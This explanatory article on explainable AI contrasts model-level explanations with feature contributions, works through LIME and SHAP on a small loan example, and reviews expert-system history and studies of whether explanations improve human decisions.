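# Explaining an AI model or explaining which features counted: what each tells people and whether it improves their decisions

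## What an explanation of an AI decision can be about

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a branch of AI research that develops ways to tell people why an AI system produced a particular output. Much of this work is for people who make decisions with a system's advice. In lending, medicine and criminal justice, organisations often do not want a machine to decide alone, so the system supplies a prediction and a person follows or overrules it. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) call this arrangement human-AI decision making in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*. Researchers have studied it using tasks such as loan approval.

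Suppose a loan officer opens an application and sees an estimated 23 percent risk that the applicant will default. This *prediction* comes from a *model*, a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to the records of earlier borrowers. The model's inputs, such as income, debt ratio or the number of late payments, are called *features*. Some models are simple enough to write on a page. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of FICO, an American credit-scoring company that trained its models with logistic regression, a method that gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. Other models, including deep neural networks, run through so many calculations that nobody can follow them from input to output. These models are usually called *black boxes*. The person who receives an explanation, in this case the loan officer, is the *explainee*.

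### Three questions about one prediction

The officer might want to know how the model computes its risks. A *model-level explanation* describes how the model turns inputs into outputs in general. It can cover the model's weights, its rules, or the kinds of applicant it tends to be wrong about. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that handing over the whole model and its training data might explain everything, but that no human could understand it. Any explanation of a complex model that a person can understand is therefore a simplification, and more than one simplification is possible.

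Or the officer might ask which features affected this prediction. The answer is a set of *feature contributions*, the amounts by which each feature raised or lowered it. If the average applicant has a predicted risk of 15 percent, the contributions for this one might be plus seven points for debt ratio, plus four for late payments and minus three for a long-standing account, for a predicted risk of 23 percent. Software computes these contributions in several ways, often with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff.

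The officer might also wonder what makes people default. An answer would be a *domain claim*, a statement about the world, in this case about borrowers. For example, people with heavy debts may have nothing to fall back on when they lose a job. Checking this claim would require studying borrowers, since inspecting the model would not settle it.

Credit scoring shows how the last two answers can differ. Lipton notes that an applicant can improve a debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending exactly as before. The better ratio changes the score but not the applicant's ability to repay a loan. An explanation that debt ratio contributed seven points to the model's score would be correct, but it would be wrong to advise the applicant that raising a credit limit would make them a safer borrower.

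In medicine the gap can be dangerous. Lipton recounts a model that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. It predicted a patient's probability of dying from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively. A feature contribution for such a patient would correctly show that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but a physician who took this to mean that asthma itself protects against death might send the patient home.

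The wording of these explanations makes this mistake easy. "The high debt ratio raised the risk by seven points" can mean that it raised the model's output or that it raised the chance that this person will fail to pay, since "risk" is the ordinary word for both. Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, describe such explanations as having the form of a causal statement, in which the outcome is Y because the feature has value X. In their example, about unemployment, a list of contributions includes membership of the 56-and-over age group. This means that the input caused the algorithm to give a high-risk assessment, but a reader will probably take it to mean that being 56 or older causes long-term unemployment, which may or may not be true.

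Wan and colleagues tested the effects of this in a European public employment agency between October 2019 and June 2020. Counsellors saw an algorithm's assessment of how likely a newly registered person was to stay unemployed for a year or more, kept it or replaced it with their own, and rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. In three of the six job centres, they also saw the six features that had contributed most to the algorithm's assessment. The researchers inferred from the counsellors' own assessments which features they treated as strong causes. When the explanation included those features, the counsellors' confidence rose relative to other cases. Six job centres is a small number to randomise, though the researchers argue that differences between the centres are very unlikely to account for the effect. Because the extra confidence came from seeing an explanation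 that matched the counsellors' own beliefs, it need not mean that the assessments were more accurate.

Other studies have also found that people treat explanations of a model as explanations of the world. In the interviews behind *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for lay users, every participant grasped feature contributions intuitively, and some assumed that the relationships were causal. *EUCA* advises designers to warn users that changing an important feature may not change the real outcome. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) studied laypeople playing an investment game and property experts estimating the listing prices of German apartments. According to the working-paper version, *Expl(AI)ned*, people who saw feature-based explanations shifted the weight they gave to each piece of information towards the weights in the explanation. They also revised their beliefs about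 what mattered for the task, but unevenly, in a pattern the researchers interpret as confirmation bias.

Feature contributions can tell people something about the world. A model that predicts default well has picked up real regularities, and Lipton allows that interpreting one may suggest hypotheses for scientists to test. Those hypotheses do need testing. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen point of comparison, and that the results become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and that are even more rarely true.

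### One case or all cases

The distinction between explaining a model and explaining which features counted is separate from the distinction between local and global explanations. A *local explanation* accounts for one output, and a *global explanation* accounts for the model's behaviour over all cases. People often merge the two distinctions because the best-known tools for computing feature contributions work on one case at a time, while descriptions of a model usually cover the whole model. Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, sorts the techniques used in experiments by scope and lists feature importance under both local and global. Ma also classes if-then rules as local explanations, since a rule can describe how the model behaves near a single case.

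The table below fills in both distinctions for the loan officer, with invented entries.

| Subject of the explanation | This applicant (local) | All applicants (global) |
|---|---|---|
| How the model computes | For applications close to this one, the model predicts default whenever the debt ratio is above 40 percent and there has been a late payment | The full list of weights, or a surrogate model, meaning a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one |
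| Which features moved the output | Debt ratio added seven points to this prediction | Averaged over all applicants, debt ratio moves the prediction more than any other feature |
| What matters in the world | This applicant may default because her employer is about to close | Heavily indebted borrowers default more often after losing a job |

The columns differ in how many cases the explanation covers. A feature that hardly matters on average can dominate the prediction for one unusual applicant, so the officer cannot infer this applicant's feature contributions from the global ranking. The rows differ in what the explanation is about. An experiment that compares a global account of a model's rules with local feature contributions therefore changes both coverage and subject, and either could cause a difference in the results.

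### From printed rules to post-hoc explanations

Builders of expert systems found that describing a program is different from justifying its advice, decades before Shapley values were used to explain credit scores. An expert system is a program that works from rules written by people. Researchers at Stanford developed one called MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on treating infections. If MYCIN asked whether a patient was a "compromised host", the physician could type WHY, and the program would print the rule that needed the answer. Typing WHY again brought up the next rule in the chain, until the physician reached one that linked steroid treatment to particular bacteria as the cause of meningitis.

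These printouts were faithful to the computation but explained little else, as Clancey found when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. He describes the problem in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article. One rule was not to prescribe tetracycline to a patient under eight, because the drug deposits in developing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. The program did not contain that reason, so MYCIN could print the rule but not justify it. In other cases there was no medical reason. MYCIN tried its rules in numerical order, so the order in which it raised possibilities often reflected only the order in which people had entered the rules, which could teach a student something about MYCIN but no medicine.

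Swartout met the same problem at MIT with a program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. In the spring of 1979 he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, which he tried to answer himself. The program's own explanation routines could handle questions about method, such as how it had calculated a target level of the drug in the body. But when a user asked why the dose should be reduced temporarily, Swartout had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981) traces the difficulty to how people write programs. The programmer needs the medical reason when writing the code, but the code runs without it.

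His remedy, XPLAIN, was to have a second program write the dosing program. The second program started with the goal of administering digitalis, split it into smaller and smaller steps using a store of medical facts and principles, and recorded how each step came about. To justify a lower dose for a patient with high calcium, XPLAIN could trace the record back to the fact that high calcium and digitalis can both lead to the same dangerous heart rhythm. This domain claim explained the program because the program had been derived from it.

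Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, later proposed a looser approach, in which a separate process builds the explanation and need not follow the route the system took. They argued that a trace of problem-solving steps suits the engineers who maintain a system far better than the people who use it. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, observed that human experts do something similar when asked how they reached a conclusion. They piece together an account from partial memory and their knowledge of the field, including textbooks. Wick even suggested that if a system's strategy is too complicated for a user, the explanation could substitute a simpler one. This approach reduces *fidelity*, the closeness of an explanation to what the model does. A reconstructed explanation can be medically sound and still be a false account of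 why the system gave its advice, which would hide the system's errors from the person who is supposed to catch them.

Users seem to like justifications. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) had twenty practising auditors evaluate the output of a simulated expert system with three types of explanation: a trace of its reasoning, a justification for that reasoning, or an account of its overall strategy. Justification changed the auditors' attitudes to the system most. Ye and Johnson note that conclusions in auditing are hard to verify. Their experiment measured whether auditors accepted the advice more, which is an improvement only if the advice was good.

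In the 1970s, Clancey and his colleagues thought of a rule's justification as objective documentation of why the rule is correct. By 1993, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, he regarded it as a rationale that somebody supplies afterwards. It can help people understand why the author wrote the rule and improve the rule, but it doesn't prove that the rule is correct.

When a computer fits a model to data, nobody writes the weight on debt ratio, so there is no author to ask and no record like XPLAIN's to search. People have to study the model itself, and Lipton divided the ways of doing so into two. *Transparency* means understanding how the model works. It can apply to the whole model, if a person could step through every calculation in a reasonable time, or to its individual parts, or to the procedure that trained it. A *post-hoc explanation* gives useful information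 about a finished model without necessarily revealing how it works. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) makes the same distinction between how a model functions internally and how it behaves.

Lipton doubted the usual assumption that simple kinds of model are inherently transparent. A linear model with thousands of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, may be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Even a single weight can be misleading. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

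This contrast is about the method of explaining, so it does not match neatly with what the loan officer wants to know. Post-hoc methods can produce feature contributions for a black box, but they can also produce a surrogate model that describes the box as a whole. With a short logistic regression, the officer could read the weights and use them to work out the contributions. The officer does not learn why people default in either case.

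### What counts as a better decision

An explanation can have other purposes, such as meeting a legal duty to the applicant, but if it is meant to improve decisions, researchers have to measure the decisions. *Decision accuracy* is the share of a person's final decisions that are correct. A bank cannot easily measure this in daily business, because it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Experimenters get around this by using past cases with known outcomes. The other relevant measure is *overreliance*, which means following the model's advice when it is wrong. A loan officer who always follows a good model's advice will have respectable accuracy, but will be no more accurate than the model alone.

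Many studies have instead asked participants how satisfied they were, how much they trusted the system or how well they felt they understood it. These ratings don't measure whether people made better decisions. Trust is useful when it rises for correct advice and falls for incorrect advice, which an average rating cannot show. Trust is also easy to manipulate. In an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani, participants were almost ten times more willing to trust a biased model after misleading explanations than after truthful ones that revealed the bias.

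A more objective-looking test is *simulation*, in which participants predict the model's output. This tests whether someone understands the model, but the loan officer's job is to judge the applicant. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* that results from the first task don't necessarily carry over to the second.

The researchers used pictures of 24 plates of food and asked whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. They simulated the AI and planted errors so that it was right three times in four. Its explanation was either four pictures of plates it had categorised as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people learned the true fat content and had to predict the AI's answer. In the second, 102 other people gave their own answer, most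 of them while seeing the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

In the simulation task, people were equally accurate with either explanation, at 64 percent, and they preferred and trusted the AI that displayed similar plates. When they had to decide for themselves, they instead preferred the list of ingredients, which they trusted more and found more helpful. But when the AI was wrong, people with the ingredient list answered correctly only 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for people who saw similar plates. Each question had only two possible answers, so the remaining answers all agreed with the AI's mistake. Ratings of understanding did not reveal this difference in accuracy, because they did not differ between the explanations.

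Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort is the reason. People who have to predict the AI's decision must study the explanation, but people judging a plate of food can skip it and accept the recommendation. They did not test this directly, but a small follow-up is consistent with it. Eleven people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which made them pay attention, and most of them preferred the similar plates, as participants had in the simulation task.

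The same experiment shows why the choice of comparison group matters. People with no AI answered 46 percent of the questions correctly. Those with *AI-only support*, meaning the model's prediction without an explanation, answered 68 percent correctly, and those with both predictions and explanations answered 74 percent correctly. So 22 of the 28 points gained came with the prediction alone, and the explanations added six points at most. An officer who receives an explanation nearly always receives the prediction too, so AI-only support is the right baseline for measuring what the explanation adds.

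The six-point difference looks more certain than it is, because only 19 people were in the AI-only group and the statistical test counted each of their answers as a separate observation, although answers from one person tend to be similar. Buçinca and colleagues did repeat both experiments, however, and got the same main results. The participants also did worse than chance on their own, so they had little knowledge to set against the AI's, while an experienced loan officer would have more.

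An overall score can also conceal what an explanation does. If the model is right in a share *a* of cases, then

decision accuracy = *a* × (accuracy when the model is right) + (1 − *a*) × (accuracy when the model is wrong).

With *a* at 0.75, the total is 0.75 × 0.81 + 0.25 × 0.48, or about 73 percent, for the ingredient list and 0.75 × 0.78 + 0.25 × 0.63, or about 74 percent, for the similar plates. People caught the AI's mistakes fifteen points more often with the similar plates, but the totals differ by only a point and a half, partly because the AI was wrong in only a quarter of the cases and partly because people with the similar plates did slightly worse when it was right. Overreliance can show up in a smaller share of cases when the model is more accurate, and an experiment that reports only the total may miss it.

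## How feature contributions are calculated and what they mean

Anyone with the weights of a short linear model can calculate its feature contributions by hand. Boosted trees and neural networks don't have a single weight for each feature, so researchers developed methods that need only the model's outputs on chosen inputs. LIME and SHAP are two of the best known.

A loan model small enough to check on paper shows what each of them calculates. It predicts an applicant's percentage risk of default from a single feature:

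risk = 10 + 20 × (missed payment)

The feature equals 1 if the applicant has missed a payment and 0 if not. The bank also records high debt as 1 or 0, but the model does not use it. The two tend to go together. Of every 100 applicants, 40 have both, 40 have neither, 10 have only the missed payment and 10 have only the high debt. Half of all applicants have missed a payment, so the average predicted risk is 20 percent. The applicant the officer is reviewing has both, and the model predicts a risk of 30 percent for her.

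### LIME

A complicated model may behave simply for inputs similar to a given case, much as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) uses this idea in LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which works in four steps.

1. Describe the case using components that a person can recognise. For a text these might be the words it contains, even if the model works with something less readable.
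2. Make many variations of the case by switching off randomly chosen components.
3. Run the model on every variation and record its output.
4. Fit a linear model to those outputs, counting the variations closest to the original case most heavily and using only a few components.

In symbols, LIME looks for the linear function *g* with the smallest value of

Σ exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

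Here *f* is the black box, *x* is the case, *z* is a variation of the case, and *z′* lists which components are on or off in *z*. D measures the distance between *z* and *x*, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The coefficients of *g* are the feature contributions.

For the loan applicant, switching a feature off means changing it from 1 to 0. The model outputs 30 for every variation with the missed payment and 10 for every variation without it, with or without high debt. The best-fitting line is 10 + 20 × (missed payment), so LIME assigns 20 points to the missed payment and none to high debt.

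LIME recovers this model exactly, because the model is already a straight line. With a curved model, the slope depends on the width of the neighbourhood, which σ sets. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model curves sharply even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They propose measuring how well the line fits the sampled variations and showing the user that figure too.

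### Shapley values and SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that LIME and five other methods all explain a model's output as a starting value plus one number for each feature. Lundberg and Lee wanted these numbers to meet three conditions. The total must equal the model's output for the case. A feature that is absent must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature makes at least as much difference as before, whichever other features are present, its number must not fall. Only the Shapley value, known in game theory since 1953, meets all three. Lundberg and Lee called their version SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations.

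Shapley's rule divides the winnings of a team. The players join one at a time, and each gets credit for the increase when they arrive. Since that increase can depend on who is already there, the rule averages it over every possible order of arrival. In SHAP the players are features. The calculation starts with nothing known about the applicant, when the best guess is the average output, and then reveals her features one by one. The contribution of feature *i* is

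φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where *n* is the number of features, *S* runs over every set of features that leaves out *i*, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The second bracket is the change from revealing feature *i*. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before it.

In any single order, the steps lead from the average output to this applicant's output, so they add up to the difference between the two. Averaging over orders preserves that total, so her contributions must add up to 30 − 20 = 10 points. LIME gave 20 because it compared her with someone who had not missed a payment, while SHAP compares her with the average across applicants, half of whom have missed one. Both figures are correct, but a clean record would lower her predicted risk by 20 points, not by the 10 that SHAP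 attributes to the missed payment.

An exact calculation requires v(S) for every subset of features, which means 64 subsets for six features and more than a billion for thirty. Fast exact algorithms exist for tree-based models. For other models, software usually works from a sample of subsets. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's methods, fits a weighted linear model as LIME does, but takes the weights from Shapley's formula.

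### Filling in the unknown features

A model cannot run with an input missing, so to find v(S) the software has to fill in the features outside *S*. There are two main ways to do this. It can draw their values from all applicants, regardless of this applicant's values for the features in *S*. Or it can draw them only from applicants who share those values, which preserves the correlation between features.

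When only the applicant's high debt is known, filling in payment history independently of debt gives an expected risk of 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20 percent, because half of all applicants have missed a payment. But of every 100 applicants, 50 have high debt, and 40 of those have missed a payment, so filling in from the correlation gives 10 + 20 × 0.8 = 26 percent. The table shows how many points each feature adds in each order.

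| Order of revealing | Missed payment (independent) | High debt (independent) | Missed payment (correlated) | High debt (correlated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| High debt first | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Average | 10 | 0 | 7 | 3 |

The contributions add up to 10 in both versions, as they must, but in the correlated version high debt gets 3 points even though the prediction did not depend on it. A second applicant has also missed a payment but has little debt. The model gives him 30 percent by the same calculation. In the correlated version, his contributions are 13 for the missed payment and minus 3 for debt, so the two applicants receive different explanations even though the model treated them identically.

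Some researchers reject the correlated version for this reason. Others object to independent filling because it produces unrealistic cases. When only high debt is known, half of the filled-in applicants have no missed payment, compared with only a fifth of real applicants with high debt. With more features, the software may run the model on a 20-year-old with thirty years of credit history, and nobody knows whether the model's output for such a person means anything. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) warns that ignoring strong correlations can make explanations very wrong, even for a simple linear model.

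*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) questioned whether Shapley values suit this purpose at all, because there are two answers. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that each version is right for a different job. Independent filling, which they call interventional, is true to the model because a feature the model ignores always gets zero. Correlated filling, which they call observational, is true to the data because it spreads credit over features that carry the same information.

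Chen and colleagues took their example of an unused feature from an American health survey of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index (BMI). BMI got no credit with independent filling, but it got some with correlated filling, and the features the model used got less. They point out that correlated filling could help an auditor. If a bank has removed a protected characteristic from its model, the contributions may reveal that the remaining features still carry information about it, though the auditor could also look at the correlations directly.

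To represent the applicant's interests, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, an online lender. They ranked each applicant's features by contribution, replaced the top ones with the average value one at a time, and recalculated the predicted risk. The risk fell much faster when the ranking came from independent filling. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the independent contribution is the feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how far the score moves when the feature is set to the average. The test still illustrates that an applicant who wants a different output has to change something the model uses.

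For the opposite case, the researchers used data on gene activity in patients with leukaemia. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, chosen at random, and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to select one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by correlated contributions recovered more of the 40. Spreading credit across similar genes helps a biologist choosing which ones to test in the laboratory, who does not care which of them the model selected. The researchers could get a similar benefit by keeping independent filling and training a model that spreads its weights more evenly. That took seconds, while preparing the correlated contributions took six hours.

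Chen and colleagues conclude that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI, and American lending law supports the same choice. A lender that denies someone credit must send a notice with the principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read the regulations as requiring reasons that accurately reflect the basis of the model's decision. On that reading, a lender could not give high debt as a reason for the applicant's 30 percent, however closely debt correlates with missed payments.

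### Why contributions are not advice about borrowers

Suppose the applicant sees "high debt: 3 points" and pays off her debt. Her predicted risk stays at 30 percent because the model does not use debt. Only the explanation changes: her contributions become 13 and minus 3 points, the same as the other applicant's.

She might still have become less likely to default, but neither version of the contributions can show whether she did. Perhaps her debt repayments left her short of cash and caused the missed payment, in which case clearing the debt would help. Perhaps losing her job caused both the debt and the missed payment, and she is still out of work. Or perhaps the missed payment came first and the debt grew out of fees and interest. All three histories fit the same split of 40, 40, 10 and 10 applicants, and so the same contributions. Once the model is trained, the calculation uses only its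 outputs and the applicants' features, not any record of who repaid.

For the same reason, a contribution of zero for high debt does not show that debt is harmless. Chen and colleagues use the word "interventional", but the intervention changes a number entered into the model, not anyone's finances. Contributions that are "true to the data" do not establish causes either, since the data contain only correlations. In the leukaemia example, a higher rank made a gene a better candidate for testing because the researchers had built the response from gene activity themselves.

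In the 1990s, doctors came close to acting on such a correlation in the pneumonia project behind the asthma example. The project aimed to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. But a less accurate system that produced readable rules had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death.

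The rule held in the records only because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and using it to decide on admission would have taken that care away. The team assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it but could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have done well because of extra care. So the team chose logistic regression, in which they could change the weight on asthma by hand.

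Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible but still readable model on 14,199 pneumonia patients and found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause. Neither way of filling in unknown features would have helped, because the pattern was in the data as well as in the model. Whether the pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2022) says the unrepaired model is good for health insurers, who need to predict what will happen under existing care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

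### When methods disagree about the same case

Even someone who only wants to describe the model has to choose a method, and the choice affects the answer. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means they rank the features in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

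Much of the disagreement between methods comes from the assumptions built into them. *GRANITE* (2026) describes two main sources. One is how methods treat correlated features, and the other is interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, a different loan model might add 20 points only for applicants who have both a missed payment and high debt. Removing either feature then removes all 20 points. A method that credits each feature with the points lost when it is removed gives 20 to each, 40 in total, while Shapley values measured against an applicant with neither feature give 10 to each. Both results describe the same model behavior but divide the credit differently. To reduce such conflicts, *GRANITE* proposes dividing the cases into regions where interactions or correlations matter little, so that the methods give more similar answers.

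Some of the variation in feature contributions is random. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that methods such as Kernel SHAP rely on random samples, so two runs on the same model and case can give different contributions. A larger sample reduces this variation, but not the variation caused by different assumptions.

Tests of which explanation is most faithful can conflict too. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three established measures of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a model flags anyone with a missed payment or a court judgment, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the missed payment passes a test of *sufficiency*, because the model still flags her when everything else is removed, but it fails a test of *comprehensiveness*, because the model also flags her when the missed payment is removed. Shanklin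 and colleagues argue that anyone choosing a test has to justify it by the purpose of the explanation. Sarpong and Commey maintain that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

### When equally accurate models give different contributions

A bank could also have ended up with a different model. Consider one that uses debt and ignores missed payments:

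risk = 10 + 20 × (high debt)

It gives the same prediction as the original model for the 80 percent of applicants who have both features or neither. If the two groups with only one feature default equally often, the models are equally accurate. But for the applicant with both features, independent filling gives 0 for the missed payment and 10 for high debt, reversing the original contributions. Correlated filling gives 3 and 7 instead of 7 and 3. The change is smaller because this method splits credit between the two features.

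*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often models that make the same prediction rank features differently on real data. The study trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, then compared their SHAP contributions on cases where all five predicted the same class. In 35.4 percent of the comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between tree-based models and 0.42 between tree-based models and logistic regression. For defendants whom both types of model classed as likely to reoffend, the main factor was prior convictions in a tree-based model and age in the logistic regression.

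The average accuracy of these models ranged from 79 to 83 percent, and models that predict the same class can still assign it different probabilities. If one model estimates a defendant's risk at 55 percent and another at 90 percent, both predict the same class, but their feature contributions add up to different totals. Some of the disagreement in the explanations may therefore reflect differences in estimated risk that are not visible when only the predicted classes are compared.

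The most important features can differ even between models of the same type. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained batches of 100 neural networks that differed only in the randomness of training, such as the starting weights or the order of the data. Networks with similar accuracy often predicted the same class for the same input even though their most important features differed. The study used four attribution methods other than SHAP, so the effect is not limited to Shapley values.

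Correlated features make some instability in rankings unavoidable. If two features carry the same information, one training run may rely more on the first and the next run on the second. A ranking can then stay the same across runs only if it is wrong about one of the models or declares a tie. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves this and gives the example of a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio, where either feature can rank first in about half of retraining runs. The paper also surveys 77 public datasets and finds unstable rankings in 68 percent. The proof and survey concern global feature importance, the ranking over all cases, so the 68 percent doesn't measure how often one applicant's main reason would change. The paper proposes averaging the contributions over 25 or more models, which produces stable rankings with ties but no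 longer describes the model that scored the applicant.

Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 models on the records of 30,000 credit card holders in Taiwan, changing only the random seed. The models performed almost identically, but some features kept a consistent rank across them and others did not, depending on how important the feature was.

This instability is a serious problem for someone using a model to study the world. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) treats it as established that equally accurate models of gene activity pick out different genes, so a shortlist from one model may depend a good deal on chance. A loan officer who wants to learn from the contributions why people default has the same problem.

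### What contributions are still good for

None of this makes the contributions false as descriptions of a model. Caraker and colleagues stress that SHAP correctly computes the Shapley values for each model. If the bank scored the applicant with the model that uses missed payments, the missed payment accounts for her result. Another model would have reached 30 percent through her debt, which might be a reason to question the bank's choice of model, but not the explanation.

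The description needs to define its terms, starting with the comparison. The missed payment contributes 10 points when the applicant is compared with the average applicant, and 20 when the comparison is with an approved applicant who has a clean record. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), which calculates reasons for credit denials by comparing applicants with others who passed, points out that an exact total confirms the arithmetic but does not show that the comparison was appropriate. A contribution for a group of related features also does not identify which one to name in a notice. A large figure for revolving credit could come from a high balance or a low limit, and the applicant would need to know which.

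A correct description of a model can also show that the model is bad. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether messages came from an online discussion group about atheism or one about Christianity. It was right on 94 percent of the messages held back for testing. LIME showed that one of its predictions relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either belief. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those came from the atheism group. The classifier had learned a pattern in this collection that would not hold for messages from elsewhere. LIME listed the words, but a person had to know that "Posting" is not evidence of atheism to recognize the problem.

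## How a model as a whole is explained

Feature contributions explain one prediction at a time. A loan officer who has read a hundred of these explanations may have an impression of how the model treats applicants, but cannot tell whether that impression will hold for the next applicant. A model-level explanation directly describes how the model behaves in general. Its form depends largely on whether a person can read the model itself.

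### Models that people can read

For the loan model with a single feature, the explanation can be the formula itself, a base risk of 10 percent plus 20 points for a missed payment. The officer can work out any prediction from it. Its fidelity is perfect because it is the same formula that the computer runs. As Lipton warned, this advantage fades when the formula is long or its features overlap.

A decision tree replaces the formula with a series of questions, and each route through them ends in a *leaf* that holds a prediction. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) fitted a tree to 2,669 patient records to predict coronary heart disease within ten years. The tree had 19 leaves, needed at most five questions for any patient, and was right 90.9 percent of the time. The researchers wrote each route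 as a rule in words. A local explanation gave only the rule that applied to the patient. A global explanation listed every rule that led to a prediction of high risk and identified the one that applied.

The list and its rules get longer as the tree grows. Sivaprasad and colleagues left out the rules for low risk so people had less to read, which works when there are only two possible predictions. For their tests with people, they used smaller trees with six to ten leaves, each fitted to a narrower group of patients. Some rules also looked wrong because a normal body mass index could appear among the conditions for high risk. The other conditions outweighed it, so the researchers worded such rules with "even if".

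An *additive model* gives each feature a curve instead of a single weight:

output = base + f₁(income) + f₂(debt ratio) + f₃(late payments) + …

The officer sees one graph per feature, reads the height of each curve at the applicant's value and adds the heights. A curve can show that the model's risk estimate hardly changes with the debt ratio until 40 percent and then climbs steeply. The readable pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues worked this way, so they could see what it had learned about asthma. A sum of separate curves cannot represent an interaction, such as debt that matters only after a missed payment. Developers can add graphs for chosen pairs of features, but those are harder to read, and a model with fifty features already has fifty curves.

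### Surrogate trees and rules

If the model is too large to read, developers can fit a small one to imitate it. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for asking questions about a model's decisions, includes a short recipe for a surrogate:

1. Train a neural network on cases with known outcomes.
2. Run the network on those cases and record its predictions.
3. Train a decision tree, at most three questions deep, on the predictions instead of the outcomes.

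The person receiving the explanation sees a decision tree with at most eight leaves. The tree was trained on the network's predictions, so it describes the network, including any of the network's mistakes that it reproduces.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists TREPAN, a 1995 method by Craven and Shavlik for extracting trees from neural networks, among the early examples of this idea. It also describes a 2020 result by Vidal and Schiffer, who showed that any random forest or boosted model, which combines the outputs of many trees, can be converted into a single surrogate tree that behaves identically. They looked for the smallest such tree, but even that may be far too big to read.

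Most surrogates therefore give up some fidelity. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) writes the choice as a sum to minimise:

(disagreement with the model) + λ × (complexity of the surrogate)

Complexity might be measured by the depth of a tree or the number of rules. A larger λ produces a shorter explanation that matches the model less well. The choice of λ depends on how much the person receiving the explanation is willing to read, so it cannot be determined by mathematics alone.

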